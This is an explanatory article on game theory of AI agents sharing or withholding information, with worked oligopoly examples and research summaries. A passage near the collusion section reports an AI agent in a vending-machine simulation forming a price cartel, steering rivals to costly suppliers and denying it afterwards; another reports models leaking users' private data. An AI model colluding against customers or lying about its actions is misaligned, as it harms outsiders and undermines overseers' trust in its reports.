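# Cooperation and defection among AI agents that share information while each pursues its own payoff

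## What does it mean for agents with separate goals to share or withhold information?

An AI agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its operator. It might buy, sell, book, negotiate or steer a vehicle. When agents with different operators meet, each usually has private information (facts the others do not know), some of which would help the others. An agent can share such a fact truthfully or withhold it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains when an agent does better by withholding, and why agents that all reason this way can end up worse off than if they had all shared.

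AI agents with separate goals already trade with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long experiment at the AI company's San Francisco office, copies of its model Claude traded personal belongings for 69 employees. The agents made 186 deals without human intervention once trading began. Each agent had instructions drawn from an interview with the employee it represented, including what that person hoped to get for a snowboard or would pay for a bicycle.

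### Two sellers in one market

In a simple example, two agents, A and B, sell rain jackets on the same online marketplace for rival shops. Most of A's customers are in the north of the country, and most of B's are in the south. A can tell from recent searches and orders that northern demand will jump next month, and B can see a similar jump coming in the south. Neither can see demand in the other's region.

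If A shared its northern forecast with B, B would send jackets there and earn $5,000 more a month. Of that, $2,000 would come from customers A would otherwise have served, and $3,000 from customers who would otherwise have found the jackets sold out. A would therefore lose $2,000 a month by sharing. Likewise, if B shared its southern forecast, A would gain $5,000 a month and B would lose $2,000. If neither shares, each earns $10,000 a month.

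Both agents are independent optimisers, meaning that each chooses its actions to raise its own payoff and gives no weight to the other's. An agent's payoff is the number it tries to maximise, here its shop's monthly profit. A strategy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it may face. These agents decide once and at the same time, so each has only two simple strategies. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

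| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 13, 13 | 8, 15 |
| **A withholds** | 15, 8 | 10, 10 |

If B shares, A earns 13 by sharing and 15 by withholding. If B withholds, A earns 8 by sharing and 10 by withholding. Withholding earns A 2 more in either case, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for an agent whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both agents withhold and each earns 10.

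That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Moving from mutual withholding to mutual sharing would give each agent 13. This would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when each side has a dominant strategy but both would do better if both chose the other strategy. Withholding here is defection, the choice that is better for oneself but leaves the group worse off than joint cooperation would.

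A would earn more by withholding even if it were certain that B was about to share, so the argument doesn't depend on distrust. Predicting B's choice more accurately, or having a friendlier opinion of B, wouldn't change the payoffs in the table.

### The sender's cost and the receiver's benefit

Two numbers determine every payoff in the table: the amount an agent loses by sharing, c, and the amount the other agent gains, b. An agent's payoff is 10, minus c if it shares, plus b if the other agent shares. With c = 2 and b = 5, mutual sharing gives each agent 10 − 2 + 5 = 13.

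Sharing information lowers an agent's own payoff by c, while b, its gain from the other agent's information, depends entirely on whether the other agent shares. An agent that maximises only its own payoff therefore shares when c is negative, meaning that sharing raises its payoff, and withholds when c is positive. If b is larger than c, two agents that both withhold are worse off than if both had shared.

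When c is negative, the sender benefits from sharing. Suppose A discovers that the zips on one supplier's jackets break within a week. If B stocks those jackets, buyers may stop trusting every jacket on the marketplace, including A's, so A gains by warning B.

When sharing information doesn't reduce the sender's payoff (c = 0), the sender is indifferent and the theory doesn't predict whether it will share. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight language models and found that some withheld facts they could have sent at no loss to themselves, even when instructed to maximise the group's success.

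When c lies between zero and b, the agents are in the prisoner's dilemma of the table. And when c exceeds b, withholding is still dominant but the pair has nothing to regret. Imagine that the forecasts set off a price war, so that each one costs its sender 6 and brings its receiver 5. Mutual sharing would then leave each shop with 9 instead of 10. Withholding no longer counts as defection, because the two agents lose nothing by it. (Their customers, who would have enjoyed the price war, might see it differently.)

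Sharing can carry a cost c even when agents are not rivals. Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed (2014), in *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents*, studied non-competing agents that all estimate the same unknown quantity from noisy measurements. Sending an estimate to a neighbour has a cost, such as the use of limited bandwidth on a radio link. Not sharing is the dominant strategy there too, although both agents in a pair would prefer mutual sharing whenever the cost is below the benefit for each. Ntemos, Pikramenos and Kalouptsidis (2021), in *Dynamic Information Sharing and Punishment Strategies*, proved that two agents tracking a changing state have no incentive to share in a game with a fixed last round. Any positive c, whatever its source, is enough to stop an independent optimiser from sharing in a single encounter. The sizes of b and c in a real market depend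 on how the sellers compete.

The example so far uses equal numbers for A and B, but when the numbers differ, sharing can leave one agent worse off. Suppose the southern forecast is worth only 1 to A, while everything else stays the same. Mutual sharing now gives A 10 − 2 + 1 = 9, and B still gets 13. The total rises from 20 to 22, but A is worse off than under mutual silence and would refuse the swap even if B were certain to keep its promise. B would have to pay A between 1 and 3 to make the exchange a Pareto improvement. Without such a payment, both agents gain only if the information each receives is worth more to it than what it loses by sharing its own.

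### Facts about the world, facts about oneself, and intentions

The northern forecast is a fact about the world, and so is the condition of a used car, the classic example to which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) returns. The seller of a sound car would gladly tell the buyer about its condition, so in the terms above, the seller's c is negative. But the buyer cannot rely on the seller's word, because the seller of a bad car would say the same thing, and so a good car may go unsold. The b and c description therefore covers an agent's reason to speak but not the listener's reason to believe. When the information is a fact about the world, a third party can often check it, as when the buyer hires an inspector.

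An agent can also share facts about itself, such as how much it values a deal, what it will do if the talks fail, and what it is capable of. These are harder for an outsider to inspect, and revealing them tends to weaken the agent's bargaining position. A seller that names the lowest price it would accept should expect to be offered that price. But withholding such facts has drawbacks too. Hammond and colleagues explain that an agent unsure of the other side's limits has to weigh the reward of a bolder demand against the risk of refusal, and some deals that would have suited both sides fall through.

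Sharing information openly does not always lead to a bad deal, though. In Anthropic's market, one agent looking for a bicycle began by saying it could spend up to $100. The seller, whose bicycle was old and needed work, asked for about $75, and they settled at $65. This was one deal in an unusually friendly market, and a tougher seller could have used the information to get a higher price.

Finally, agents can share their intentions. A might announce that it will send 500 jackets north next week. No inspector can check this today, because A hasn't acted yet and can change its plan after B reacts. This hardly matters between agents with identical goals, since none has a reason to lie and the others can plan around the announcement. When goals differ, A may be stating its real plan or trying to scare B out of the north, and B can't tell which from the announcement alone.

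### How AI research gave up the benevolent agent

Early work on groups of AI agents avoided these difficulties by assuming that the agents' goals were identical or did not conflict. Such agents automatically trade data and carry out one another's requests. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) observed that virtually everyone in distributed AI, then a young field that studied how several programs could solve problems together, made this assumption. The paper named it the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it, writing that an agent with its own goals "will not necessarily help another agent with information or with actions".

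Rosenschein and Genesereth's main example was autonomous land vehicles in combat, which will meet both friends and foes. Knowing which is which doesn't settle how the vehicles should treat each other, because two vehicles from different battalions, or from two NATO allies, can have different goals, and two enemies may both gain by putting off a fight. These are mixed-motive settings, in which the agents' interests are neither the same nor completely opposed. They also described an automated secretary, much closer to present-day products, that arranges a meeting with another secretary while representing its owner's wishes.

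They proposed binding deals to resolve the dilemma. Each agent submits a list of joint outcomes that it would accept. If the lists overlap, an arbiter picks an outcome from the overlap and every agent has to carry out its part. In the jacket market, A would list "A withholds, B shares", which brings it 15, and "both share", which brings it 13. It would leave off the outcomes in which it alone shares or both withhold. B would list "A shares, B withholds" and "both share". Only "both share" appears on both lists, so the arbiter picks it and both agents have to share.

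The proof requires the agents to know that all of them reason about offers in this way. It also depends heavily on agents being compelled to keep their agreements. Without that, an agent that has agreed to share can still earn 2 more by withholding, as in the original table. Rosenschein and Genesereth assumed an enforcer but did not explain where one would come from.

### Loyal agents and bad outcomes

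Building every agent to serve the right goals faithfully does not guarantee that such games disappear, as *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows with a small game. Two agents jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality for its own part, a whole number from 0 to 7, and the quality of the whole service equals that of the weaker part. An agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part has the lower quality, or 2 if the parts are equal.

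When both parts have quality 7, each agent receives 9. If one agent lowers its part to 6, the whole service falls to 6, but that agent collects the full bonus and receives 10. The other agent then receives 6, and its best response is to lower its own part to 5, which raises its payoff to 9. Each cut gives the other agent a reason to cut further, until both parts are at 0 and each agent receives 2. Neither agent then gains by raising its quality alone, because the service would stay at 0 and that agent would lose its share of the bonus.

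Unlike the jacket sellers, these agents have no dominant strategy, since the best reply to 7 is 6 and the best reply to 4 is 3. Both choosing 0 is still the only Nash equilibrium, and Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms that optimize only their own payoff would also end up there.

A bonus of 4 on a scale of 7 is perhaps not a "slight" difference of interests, but a much smaller bonus can produce the same result. An agent that undercuts an equal partner by one step loses that step and gains half the bonus, so the agents keep undercutting each other as long as half the bonus is worth more than one step. Conitzer's lecture slides, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, use qualities from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and a bonus of 22, and each agent's payoff falls from 111 to 11. With steps of one, a bonus of 3 would cause the same loss.

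Conitzer and Oesterheld offer two readings of the game. Both agents may serve humanity as a whole, each with a small flaw in its goals, or each may perfectly serve its own group of people, where the two groups want slightly different things. The second reading fits agents with separate operators, and in it neither agent is disloyal. Suppose two such agents produce a joint demand forecast that is only as good as the smaller of the data sets they contribute. Each operator wants a good forecast but would slightly prefer to give away less data than the other. As a result, two agents that serve their operators perfectly contribute nothing.

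### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent AI systems into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal and still fail to reach it. In one experiment, two language models shared a road with an ambulance, and neither had anything to gain from failing to coordinate. One had been trained to follow the American rule of pulling right for an ambulance, and the other had been trained on Indian data that required pulling left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this special training failed in 2 of 40.

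Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that leaves a Pareto improvement unused. Examples include wars, lawsuits, an overfished lake, and two jacket sellers who earn 10 each when they could have earned 13 each.

Conitzer's slides use self-driving cars to distinguish having a common goal from sharing information. In the first example, a fleet has one common objective, but the cars exchange no data for privacy reasons. They may get in each other's way, but only because they lack information, so a data link would help. In the second, the cars pool all their data, but each acts for its own occupant. These cars can have full information about one another and still compete for the same parking space.

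Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group. Hammond and colleagues cite the German petrol market, where many stations began using adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, at drivers' expense.

The same agent can take part in both conflict and collusion. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an Andon Labs simulation in which rival agents ran vending machines at one location. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also went beyond withholding information by steering its competitors towards expensive suppliers, and later denied having done so. A designer would want the agents to exchange honest information about suppliers to reduce this kind of deception, but to stop discussing prices to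 prevent the cartel. Similarly, more customers find a jacket in stock if the jacket sellers exchange forecasts, but customers may well pay more if the sellers exchange next month's prices.

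## How is a game of information sharing written down and solved?

The jacket market example has so far assumed that an agent loses 2 by sharing and that its rival gains 5. A model can derive such numbers from how much each shop sells and at what price. Economists have built such models for competing firms since the early 1980s, and *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly* (Raith, 1993) fits virtually all of the early ones into a single framework. An oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers. The models differ in a few modeling choices, some of which determine whether the agents share at all.

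### Who plays, and what each player knows

The players are again A and B. Each maximises its shop's profit, so its goal is the same as its operator's, which isn't always true of real agents.

A game of information sharing is a Bayesian game because the players have private information. In the form that the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, the game begins with a random draw of the unknown facts, and each player sees only some of them. Every player knows the odds of the draw, so it can work out from what it sees how likely the other facts are and what the other players probably believe. This requires common knowledge of the odds and the payoffs, meaning that every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on.

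Suppose both shops now sell across the whole country. The strength of demand is a = 100 + t1 + t2, where t1 is the news from the north and t2 is the news from the south. Each is independently +10 or −10 with equal probability. A sees only t1, and B sees only t2.

Other models distribute the information differently. In *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing* (Li, 1985), every firm gets a noisy reading of the same demand, so even before sharing, a firm can infer something about its rivals' readings from its own. In *Supply Chain Information Sharing among Competitors* (Çelik, Çavdar and Pazour, 2026), a firm may get no information. A shock may hit one of several markets, and each firm has its own probability of detecting it, so a firm that detects nothing can't be sure that no shock occurred.

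### When the agents decide, and who receives the news

A and B decide whether to share before they see their news, and they can't change the decision later. This requires a commitment, an arrangement that makes an agent carry out a promised action even when it would later prefer another. Li assumes an outside agency that passes on whatever the firms promised to release. For two shops, a standing data feed between their sales systems could serve the same purpose.

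Çelik and colleagues also have firms decide whether to share their information before seeing it, by choosing whether to join a platform that sends each member's findings to all the others. They note that in supply-chain research on pairs of firms, each firm usually sees its information first and then decides whether to share it.

The messages in the jacket market are always true. Kirby (1988) made the same assumption in a model of a trade association that pools its members' information. The assumption is reasonable for verifiable disclosure, where the receiver can check the message, but much less so for cheap talk. Cheap talk messages have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked, so an agent could send false information.

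The model also needs a rule for who receives each message. Currarini and Feri's survey *Information sharing in oligopoly* distinguishes unilateral disclosure from quid pro quo exchange. With unilateral disclosure, a firm receives whatever the others release, even if it releases nothing. In a quid pro quo exchange, a firm that withholds its information also loses access to everyone else's. The jacket market uses unilateral disclosure, so B receives A's news whether or not B sends its own.

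Finally, each shop chooses how many jackets to offer without seeing the other's choice, which economists call Cournot competition. The answer could change if the shops chose prices instead. Vives's *Duopoly information equilibrium* (1985) found that for two sellers of similar goods, withholding information is dominant when they choose quantities, and sharing it is dominant when they choose prices.

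### Solving the game backwards

The solution concept is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent has a rule that specifies an action for each set of information it might have. Each action must maximise the agent's expected payoff, given what it knows and the rules the others follow.

The calculation starts with the last stage, finding the equilibrium quantities and profits for every combination of sharing decisions. Those profits become the payoffs in a two-by-two game about sharing, like the table for the original jacket market. Working backwards also rules out empty threats. A can't scare B into sharing by threatening to flood the market, because B knows that doing so wouldn't be worthwhile for A when the time came.

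Let q1 and q2 be the quantities that A and B offer. A's price is a − q1 − g × q2, and B's price is a − q2 − g × q1. The number g measures how strongly the two shops compete. At g = 0 one shop's sales have no effect on the other's price, and at g = 1 customers treat the jackets as identical. The worked example uses g = 0.5 and no costs, so A's profit is

q1 × (a − q1 − 0.5 × q2).

When A chooses q1, it doesn't know everything in this expression. Let m be its best estimate of a − 0.5 × q2. Its expected profit is then q1 × (m − q1), which is largest when q1 is half of m. At that quantity m equals 2 × q1, so the expected profit is q1 × (2 × q1 − q1), or q1 squared.

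Expected profit before any news arrives is therefore the expected square of an agent's own quantity. The expected square of any number is its average squared plus its variance, which measures how widely it spreads around the average. The average quantity here is 40 whether or not the agents share, since 40 is half of 100 − 0.5 × 40, so every arrangement gives each agent an expected profit of 1,600 plus the variance of its own quantity. Currarini and Feri show more generally that when the sharing arrangement changes, a firm's expected profit changes in proportion to the variance of its own action.

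**Neither shares.** A can't infer anything about the southern news from the northern news, so A expects B to offer 40 jackets on average. A offers half of 100 + t1 − 20, which is 45 after good news and 35 after bad news. The squares are 2,025 and 1,225, which average 1,625. B's calculation is the same.

**If both agents share,** both know a, and each offers 0.4 × a. Demand is 120 a quarter of the time, 100 half of the time and 80 a quarter of the time, so the quantities are 48, 40 and 32. The average squared quantity is 1,632.

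**If only A shares**, both agents know t1, and each adjusts its offer by 0.4 × t1. Only B knows t2, so B also adjusts its offer by 0.5 × t2. A therefore offers 44 or 36 jackets and earns 1,616 on average. B offers 49, 41, 39 or 31, depending on t1 and t2, and earns 1,641 on average.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 1632, 1632 | 1616, 1641 |
| **A withholds** | 1641, 1616 | 1625, 1625 |

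Sharing lowers A's profit by 9 whatever B does, and B's sharing raises it by 16 whatever A does. So c = 9 and b = 16, withholding is dominant, and when both agents withhold, each earns 7 less than if both had shared. The units are arbitrary, so these profits shouldn't be compared with the 10 and 13 in the earlier table, but both games are prisoner's dilemmas.

The result depends on the rule about who receives the news. Under a quid pro quo exchange, A could get B's news only by sharing its own. If B joined the exchange, A would join too, because it would get 1,632 by joining and 1,625 by staying out. The payoffs are the ones in the table, but the two outcomes in which only one agent shares are no longer available.

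### Why sharing costs the sender

When B withholds, sharing costs A 9 on average, because A loses more by sharing good news than it gains by sharing bad news. If A withholds good news, B offers 40 jackets on average, A offers 45, and A earns 2,025. If A shares the good news, B raises its average to 44 and A earns only 1,936, a loss of 89. If A shares bad news, B cuts its average to 36 and A's profit rises from 1,225 to 1,296, a gain of 71. The loss is larger because A sells more jackets in a good month, so a fall in price reduces its profit more.

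This is why it matters when the agents decide whether to share. If A decided after seeing its news, it would want to send bad news and withhold good news. B would then learn to read A's silence as good news, so A could no longer hide good news by staying silent. In the worked example, A decides in advance, so B learns nothing from its silence.

The general formulas follow from how strongly the agents respond to news. An agent changes its quantity by t/2 in response to a fact that only it knows, and by t/(2 + g) in response to a fact that both know. It responds less to shared news because its rival is responding too. The variance of each t is 10 squared, or 100, so a private fact adds 100/4 = 25 to its owner's expected profit, and a shared fact adds 100/(2 + g)² to each agent's. When A shares, B gains the value of a shared fact, and A exchanges the value of a private fact for that of a shared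 one:

b = 100/(2 + g)²

c = 25 − b

For g = 0.5 these give 16 and 9. For any positive g, b is below 25, so c is positive and withholding pays. (Once g exceeds about 0.83, c is larger than b, and the agents no longer lose anything by withholding.)

The 100 in the formula for b is the variance of the news. The average level of demand is also 100, but it does not enter the formula. Both b and c grow with the variance, so there is little to gain or lose from sharing in a steady market. If the news moved demand by 20 instead of 10, b and c would be four times as large, at 64 and 36.

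The agents could also share only part of what they know. Suppose A sends B a blurred version of its news that gives B half as much information, measured by variance. Then b and c both halve, to 8 and 4.5, and A still does better by saying nothing. In Li's model, firms can also release any fraction of their information, and in the only symmetric equilibrium they all release none. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, likewise let firms choose how fully to reveal their signals and found no sharing in equilibrium, however closely the signals were correlated.

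*Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (Liu and Rahimian, 2026) studies a platform that adds noise to firms' reports before pooling them. It proves that, for two identical firms selling the same product, no amount of noise makes joining worthwhile unless the platform contributes some information of its own. Noise protects the sender but makes the pooled information less useful to everyone who receives it.

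### Agents that want to beat each other

Suppose that an operator tells its agent to outperform the shop next door, and that the agent takes this literally. Its payoff is now its own profit minus its rival's. Each shop's profit contains the term −g × q1 × q2, so subtracting one profit from the other removes it. A's payoff becomes

(a × q1 − q1²) − (a × q2 − q2²).

A's choice of q1 affects only the first bracket, so its best quantity is half of what it expects a to be, whatever the value of g. The expected value of the first bracket is then the expected square of q1. The same holds for B, so A's payoff reduces to the variance of its own quantity minus the variance of B's.

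If neither agent shares, each quantity is 50 plus half of the agent's own news. Both variances are 25, so A's payoff, the difference between them, is 0. If only A shares, B responds to both pieces of news. B's variance rises to 50 while A's stays at 25, so A's payoff falls to −25. If B shares, A gets +25 by withholding and 0 by sharing. Sharing therefore lowers A's payoff by 25 whether or not B shares.

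At g = 0 the shops don't compete for customers, and c is zero. Sharing leaves A's own profit at 2,525 and raises B's from 2,525 to 2,550. An agent that maximised its own profit would be indifferent and might as well share, but one that wants to be ahead of its rival withholds, because the rival would gain. It would even withhold news that would raise its own profit if sharing would raise the rival's by more.

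The agents' payoffs now always add up to zero. *Nash equilibrium in asymmetric multi-players zero-sum game with two strategic variables* (2018) treats relative profit among four firms as a zero-sum game in the same way. No outcome can then be better than another for both agents, so withholding information isn't defection by the agents' own standards. Their operators may disagree if they care about money. With g = 0.5, each shop offers 50 jackets on average instead of 40, which lowers the price, and each shop earns 1,275 instead of 1,625.

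An agent that wants to beat its rival behaves differently from one that guards against the worst its rival could do. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analyses two firms of the second kind, for which the worst case is that the other produces at full capacity. They may produce less than in a Nash equilibrium, and when capacity is moderately limited, this caution raises the price and both firms' profits. With much larger capacities, they become too cautious and earn less, and if capacities are large enough, they stop producing.

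### When the agent's goal differs from its operator's

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) drop the assumption that an agent wants what its operator wants. They write down two games with the same actions but different payoffs. They use the agents' payoffs to predict what the agents will do, and the operators' payoffs to measure how good the result is for the people involved.

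In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway, worth 6 to a car, or a seafront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers that value by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. Both cars take the motorway and get 3 each, although splitting up would give them an average of 4, which is a failure of cooperation. If one of the passengers wanted to see the sea, there is also a failure of control, because that passenger's car pursued the wrong goal. As in Conitzer and Oesterheld's service game, loyal and capable agents don't guarantee a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even with such agents, the only equilibrium can waste almost everything the operators could have gained.

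An AI agent's goal can differ from its operator's because of how its developers trained it. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI adviser whose payoff depends on its conversation with the user, not on what happens after the user acts. For instance, the adviser may maximise how helpful its advice seems at the time. In the jacket market, a similar agent whose goal was to seem helpful to everyone might answer if B asked about northern demand. Its operator would lose 9, but the agent's own payoff wouldn't include that loss.

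Language models give away information their operators would want kept private. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, had models negotiate and handle requests for a user, then had a second model try to reconstruct the user's private facts from the replies. The share of sensitive information leaked, weighted by how damaging it was, came to 11% for Claude Opus 4.8, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 58% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models as negotiators. They revealed the user's reservation value, the limit beyond which the user would refuse a deal, in 2% to 80% of episodes.

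An analyst who put the operators' profits in the payoff table would predict that such agents withhold information, but they often share it. Huang and colleagues brought models' behavior closer to this prediction by training them on a reward that rose with success at the task and fell with the amount leaked. Leakage from Qwen3-4B dropped from 58% to 19%. In the jacket market, this training would correspond to including the operator's c in the agent's own payoff.

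Operators may also create such a gap on purpose. *Sales or Profits* (Brady, 2025) studies two firms that first choose whether to maximise profit or sales and then choose their quantities. The jacket market shows why a firm might not choose profit. Suppose demand is fixed at 100, leaving the news aside. If A's operator rewards its agent partly for sales, so that it offers 43 jackets instead of 40, and B's agent knows this, B's best reply is to offer slightly fewer. A's profit then rises from 1,600 to about 1,607. But B's operator can do the same, and if both agents offer 43 jackets, each shop earns about 1,527. In this example, an operator gains from rewarding sales only if the other operator sticks to profit.

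An operator may have a reason to mislead its own agent. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) examines this problem, using automated bidding for online adverts as its real-world case. It cites earlier research which found that advertisers can gain by misreporting their constraints to their own bidding software, in both first-price and second-price auctions. An agent's behaviour can then be a poor guide to what its operator wants, even if the agent pursues its stated goal perfectly.

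### Limited reasoning and unknown payoffs

The solution also assumes that each agent finds its best quantity exactly. In the jacket market, an agent that misses its best quantity by some number of jackets loses the square of that number in profit. A miss of 3 jackets lowers profit by 9, as much as sharing does, so the incentive to withhold is easy to overlook. If neither agent shares, A's profit in a single month can range from 962.5 to 2,362.5, depending on the news. An agent that tried both sharing and withholding and compared its average profits would need thousands of months to notice a difference of 9.

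Sourbut and colleagues measure an agent's capability by where its reply falls on a scale from its worst possible reply to its best. They construct games in which perfect reasoning gives every player its ideal payoff, but slight errors by all of them can leave everyone close to their worst. Equilibrium predictions may fit language models better when the models reason for longer. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirshner and colleagues in which models chose contracts and levels of effort, and more deliberation moved their behaviour closer to equilibrium.

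Real agents may not know the payoffs. A Bayesian game can handle some of this uncertainty by letting chance draw the payoffs too. Suppose A thinks g is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, and both agents will learn g before they choose quantities. A negative g means the two shops' goods help each other sell, as rain jackets and rain trousers might. At g = −0.5 the formula gives c = −19.4, so sharing would benefit A. The average of this and the 9 at g = 0.5 is −5.2, so A shares, though it would have withheld if it had known g was 0.5.

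This works only if the agents agree on the odds, and someone has to obtain those odds. Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate their measures from records of the agents' actions and everyone's payoffs. Differences between the agents' and the operators' goals were fairly easy to estimate, because they can be read directly from the recorded payoffs. Capability was much harder to estimate, because judging how well an agent played means comparing its result with outcomes that may never have occurred.

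## In which kinds of competition does withholding pay?

Withholding is dominant in the jacket market because the two shops are fairly close rivals, choose quantities, and have news about demand that both face. Changing any one of these conditions can make sharing the better choice.

### Close rivals and distant ones

In the worked example, the strength of competition between the shops, g, was 0.5. The same formulas for b and c give the results for other values of g.

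| g | Receiver's benefit b | Sender's cost c | Gain to each from mutual sharing (b − c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 44.4 | −19.4 | 63.9 |
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.83 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 13.9 | −2.8 |

Sharing is the dominant strategy when g is negative. If A tells a seller of rain trousers that demand will be strong, that seller stocks more trousers and A sells more jackets. At g = 0, A is indifferent between sharing and withholding. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when g is between 0 and about 0.83, and above that range mutual sharing would lower both sellers' profits. Two sellers of identical jackets (g = 1) would each lose 2.8 by exchanging forecasts.

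Vives found a similar limit for two firms that have imperfect readings of the same demand. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, calculates that this limit lies between 2/3 and 0.83, depending on how accurate the readings are. When the readings are very noisy, they are almost unrelated to each other, like the northern and southern news, so the limit is 0.83, as in the jacket market. The limit falls as the number of firms rises. Currarini and Feri (2007), in *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, restate Raith's general result for any number of firms. For ten firms, it implies that complete pooling always raises profits if g is below 0.18 and always lowers them if g is above 0.48.

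Some of the earliest papers covered only identical goods. Novshek and Sonnenschein (1982) concluded that firms would be indifferent to pooling their information. Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*, traced this result to a shortcut in their calculation, which assumed that each firm believes its rival's reading is the same as its own. That belief is correct only if the readings contain no errors. Using the exact calculation, Clarke found that the firms never all want to pool, because a firm gains from pooling only if it knows much less than its rival, in which case the rival refuses.

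Li added that the advantage of withholding shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows or their readings become more accurate. One more disclosure hardly matters when the market already has a great deal of information.

Even sellers of identical goods can gain from pooling if each extra unit costs steadily more to produce. In Kirby's model, each firm's cost is d times the square of its output. If readings are fairly accurate and the price falls by 1 for each unit sold, Kirby's formula implies that pooling raises profits for two firms once d exceeds 0.42, and for fourteen firms once d exceeds about 5.4. When costs rise steeply, producing the wrong amount is expensive, so a better forecast is worth more to each firm than the advantage it gives up by sharing. Joining a quid pro quo exchange is then a Nash equilibrium.

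### Quantities or prices, demand or costs

Suppose the two shops set prices instead of quantities, with the same customers and g = 0.5. A's best price is a quarter of its estimate of demand plus a quarter of the price it expects from B. If only A knows the northern news t, it changes its price by t/4. If B knows too, both change their prices by t/3. When the news is good, sharing it lets A charge more because B also charges more. On average, A gains 6.5 by sharing, and B gains 14.8.

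The result also depends on what the news is about. Suppose everyone knows that demand is 100, but each shop's cost per jacket is 10 above or below usual, and only that shop knows which. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information transmission*, showed that both results for demand are reversed when the private information is about costs. The table gives the dominant strategy in each case, with the values of c and b for the jacket market at g = 0.5.

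| | News about shared demand | News about one's own costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents choose quantities** | Withhold (c = 9, b = 16) | Share (c = −3.4, b = 1.8) |
| **Agents choose prices** | Share (c = −6.5, b = 14.8) | Withhold (c = 4.3, b = 2.4) |

Only the top left cell is a prisoner's dilemma. In the bottom right cell, c is larger than b, so the shops are better off if neither shares. *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly* (Shapiro, 1986) supports the result in the top right cell for whole industries. When firms choose quantities and demand is linear, an exchange that includes every firm is the only arrangement that no group of firms would want to leave.

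### How rivals' actions move together

If B offers more jackets, A's best reply is to offer fewer. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. But if B charges more, A's best reply is to charge more too, which makes the two prices strategic complements.

When agents share news about demand, their actions rise and fall together. If two shops compete by choosing how many jackets to sell, sharing hurts the sender, because both bring extra jackets to market in the same month. Sharing helps the sender if the shops compete on price instead, because both then charge more in the months when customers will pay more.

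News about costs has different effects. When the agents choose quantities and A's costs are low, A offers more jackets. If B knows A's costs are low, it offers fewer, which helps A because A is selling the most at that point. When the agents choose prices, low costs lead A to cut its price, and B cuts its own price if it knows about A's costs. A then faces a cheaper rival just when it earns the most on each jacket, so it prefers to keep its costs secret.

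B learns about both A's profits and its own from the northern news. In the worked example with quantities, if the news affected only the price of A's jackets, sharing it would raise A's profit by 3.4, as with cost news, because B would make fewer jackets in good months. But B also learns that its own jackets will sell for more, and its response to that lowers A's profit by 12.4, for a net loss of 9.

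In their survey, Currarini and Feri credit Raith with this explanation and conclude that whether information is about demand or cost doesn't determine whether withholding it pays. For instance, a shop could safely reveal that its own loyalty scheme is doing well, although that is news about demand. Their claim that it always pays to let rivals learn about one's own profits is too general. It fails in the bottom right cell of the table, price competition with uncertain costs, which their profit formula doesn't cover.

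### When more information hurts

A lone decision maker never loses by learning something, because it can always ignore the information. If A had the market to itself, knowing the northern news would raise its expected profit from 2,500 to 2,525, and knowing the southern news as well would raise it to 2,550. The statistician David Blackwell generalized this idea in the early 1950s by proving that one source of information is at least as good as a second for every lone decision maker exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first.

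This no longer holds when others react. When two sellers of identical jackets exchange forecasts, each knows twice as much as before but earns 2.8 less. Kirby makes the same point about trade associations. The pooled figure is always more informative in Blackwell's sense, but the firms don't always prefer a market in which they all have it.

An agent can even lose by learning something it keeps to itself. Suppose the jackets are identical and A orders first while B watches. Demand is 110 or 90 with equal probability. If neither agent knows which, A orders 50 jackets and earns 1,250 on average.

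Now suppose A learns the demand figure, and B knows that A has it but can't see it. When demand is 110, A would like B to think it is 90, so that B orders less. If B knew demand too, A's best order at 90 would be 45. But when B can't see the figure, an order of 45 doesn't convince it that demand is 90, because A would gain by placing the same order at 110. In the standard solution, A has to cut its order to about 30 when demand is 90, which is so low that A wouldn't gain by placing the same order at 110. A's average profit is then about 1,209, compared with 1,262.5 if B could check the figure for itself.

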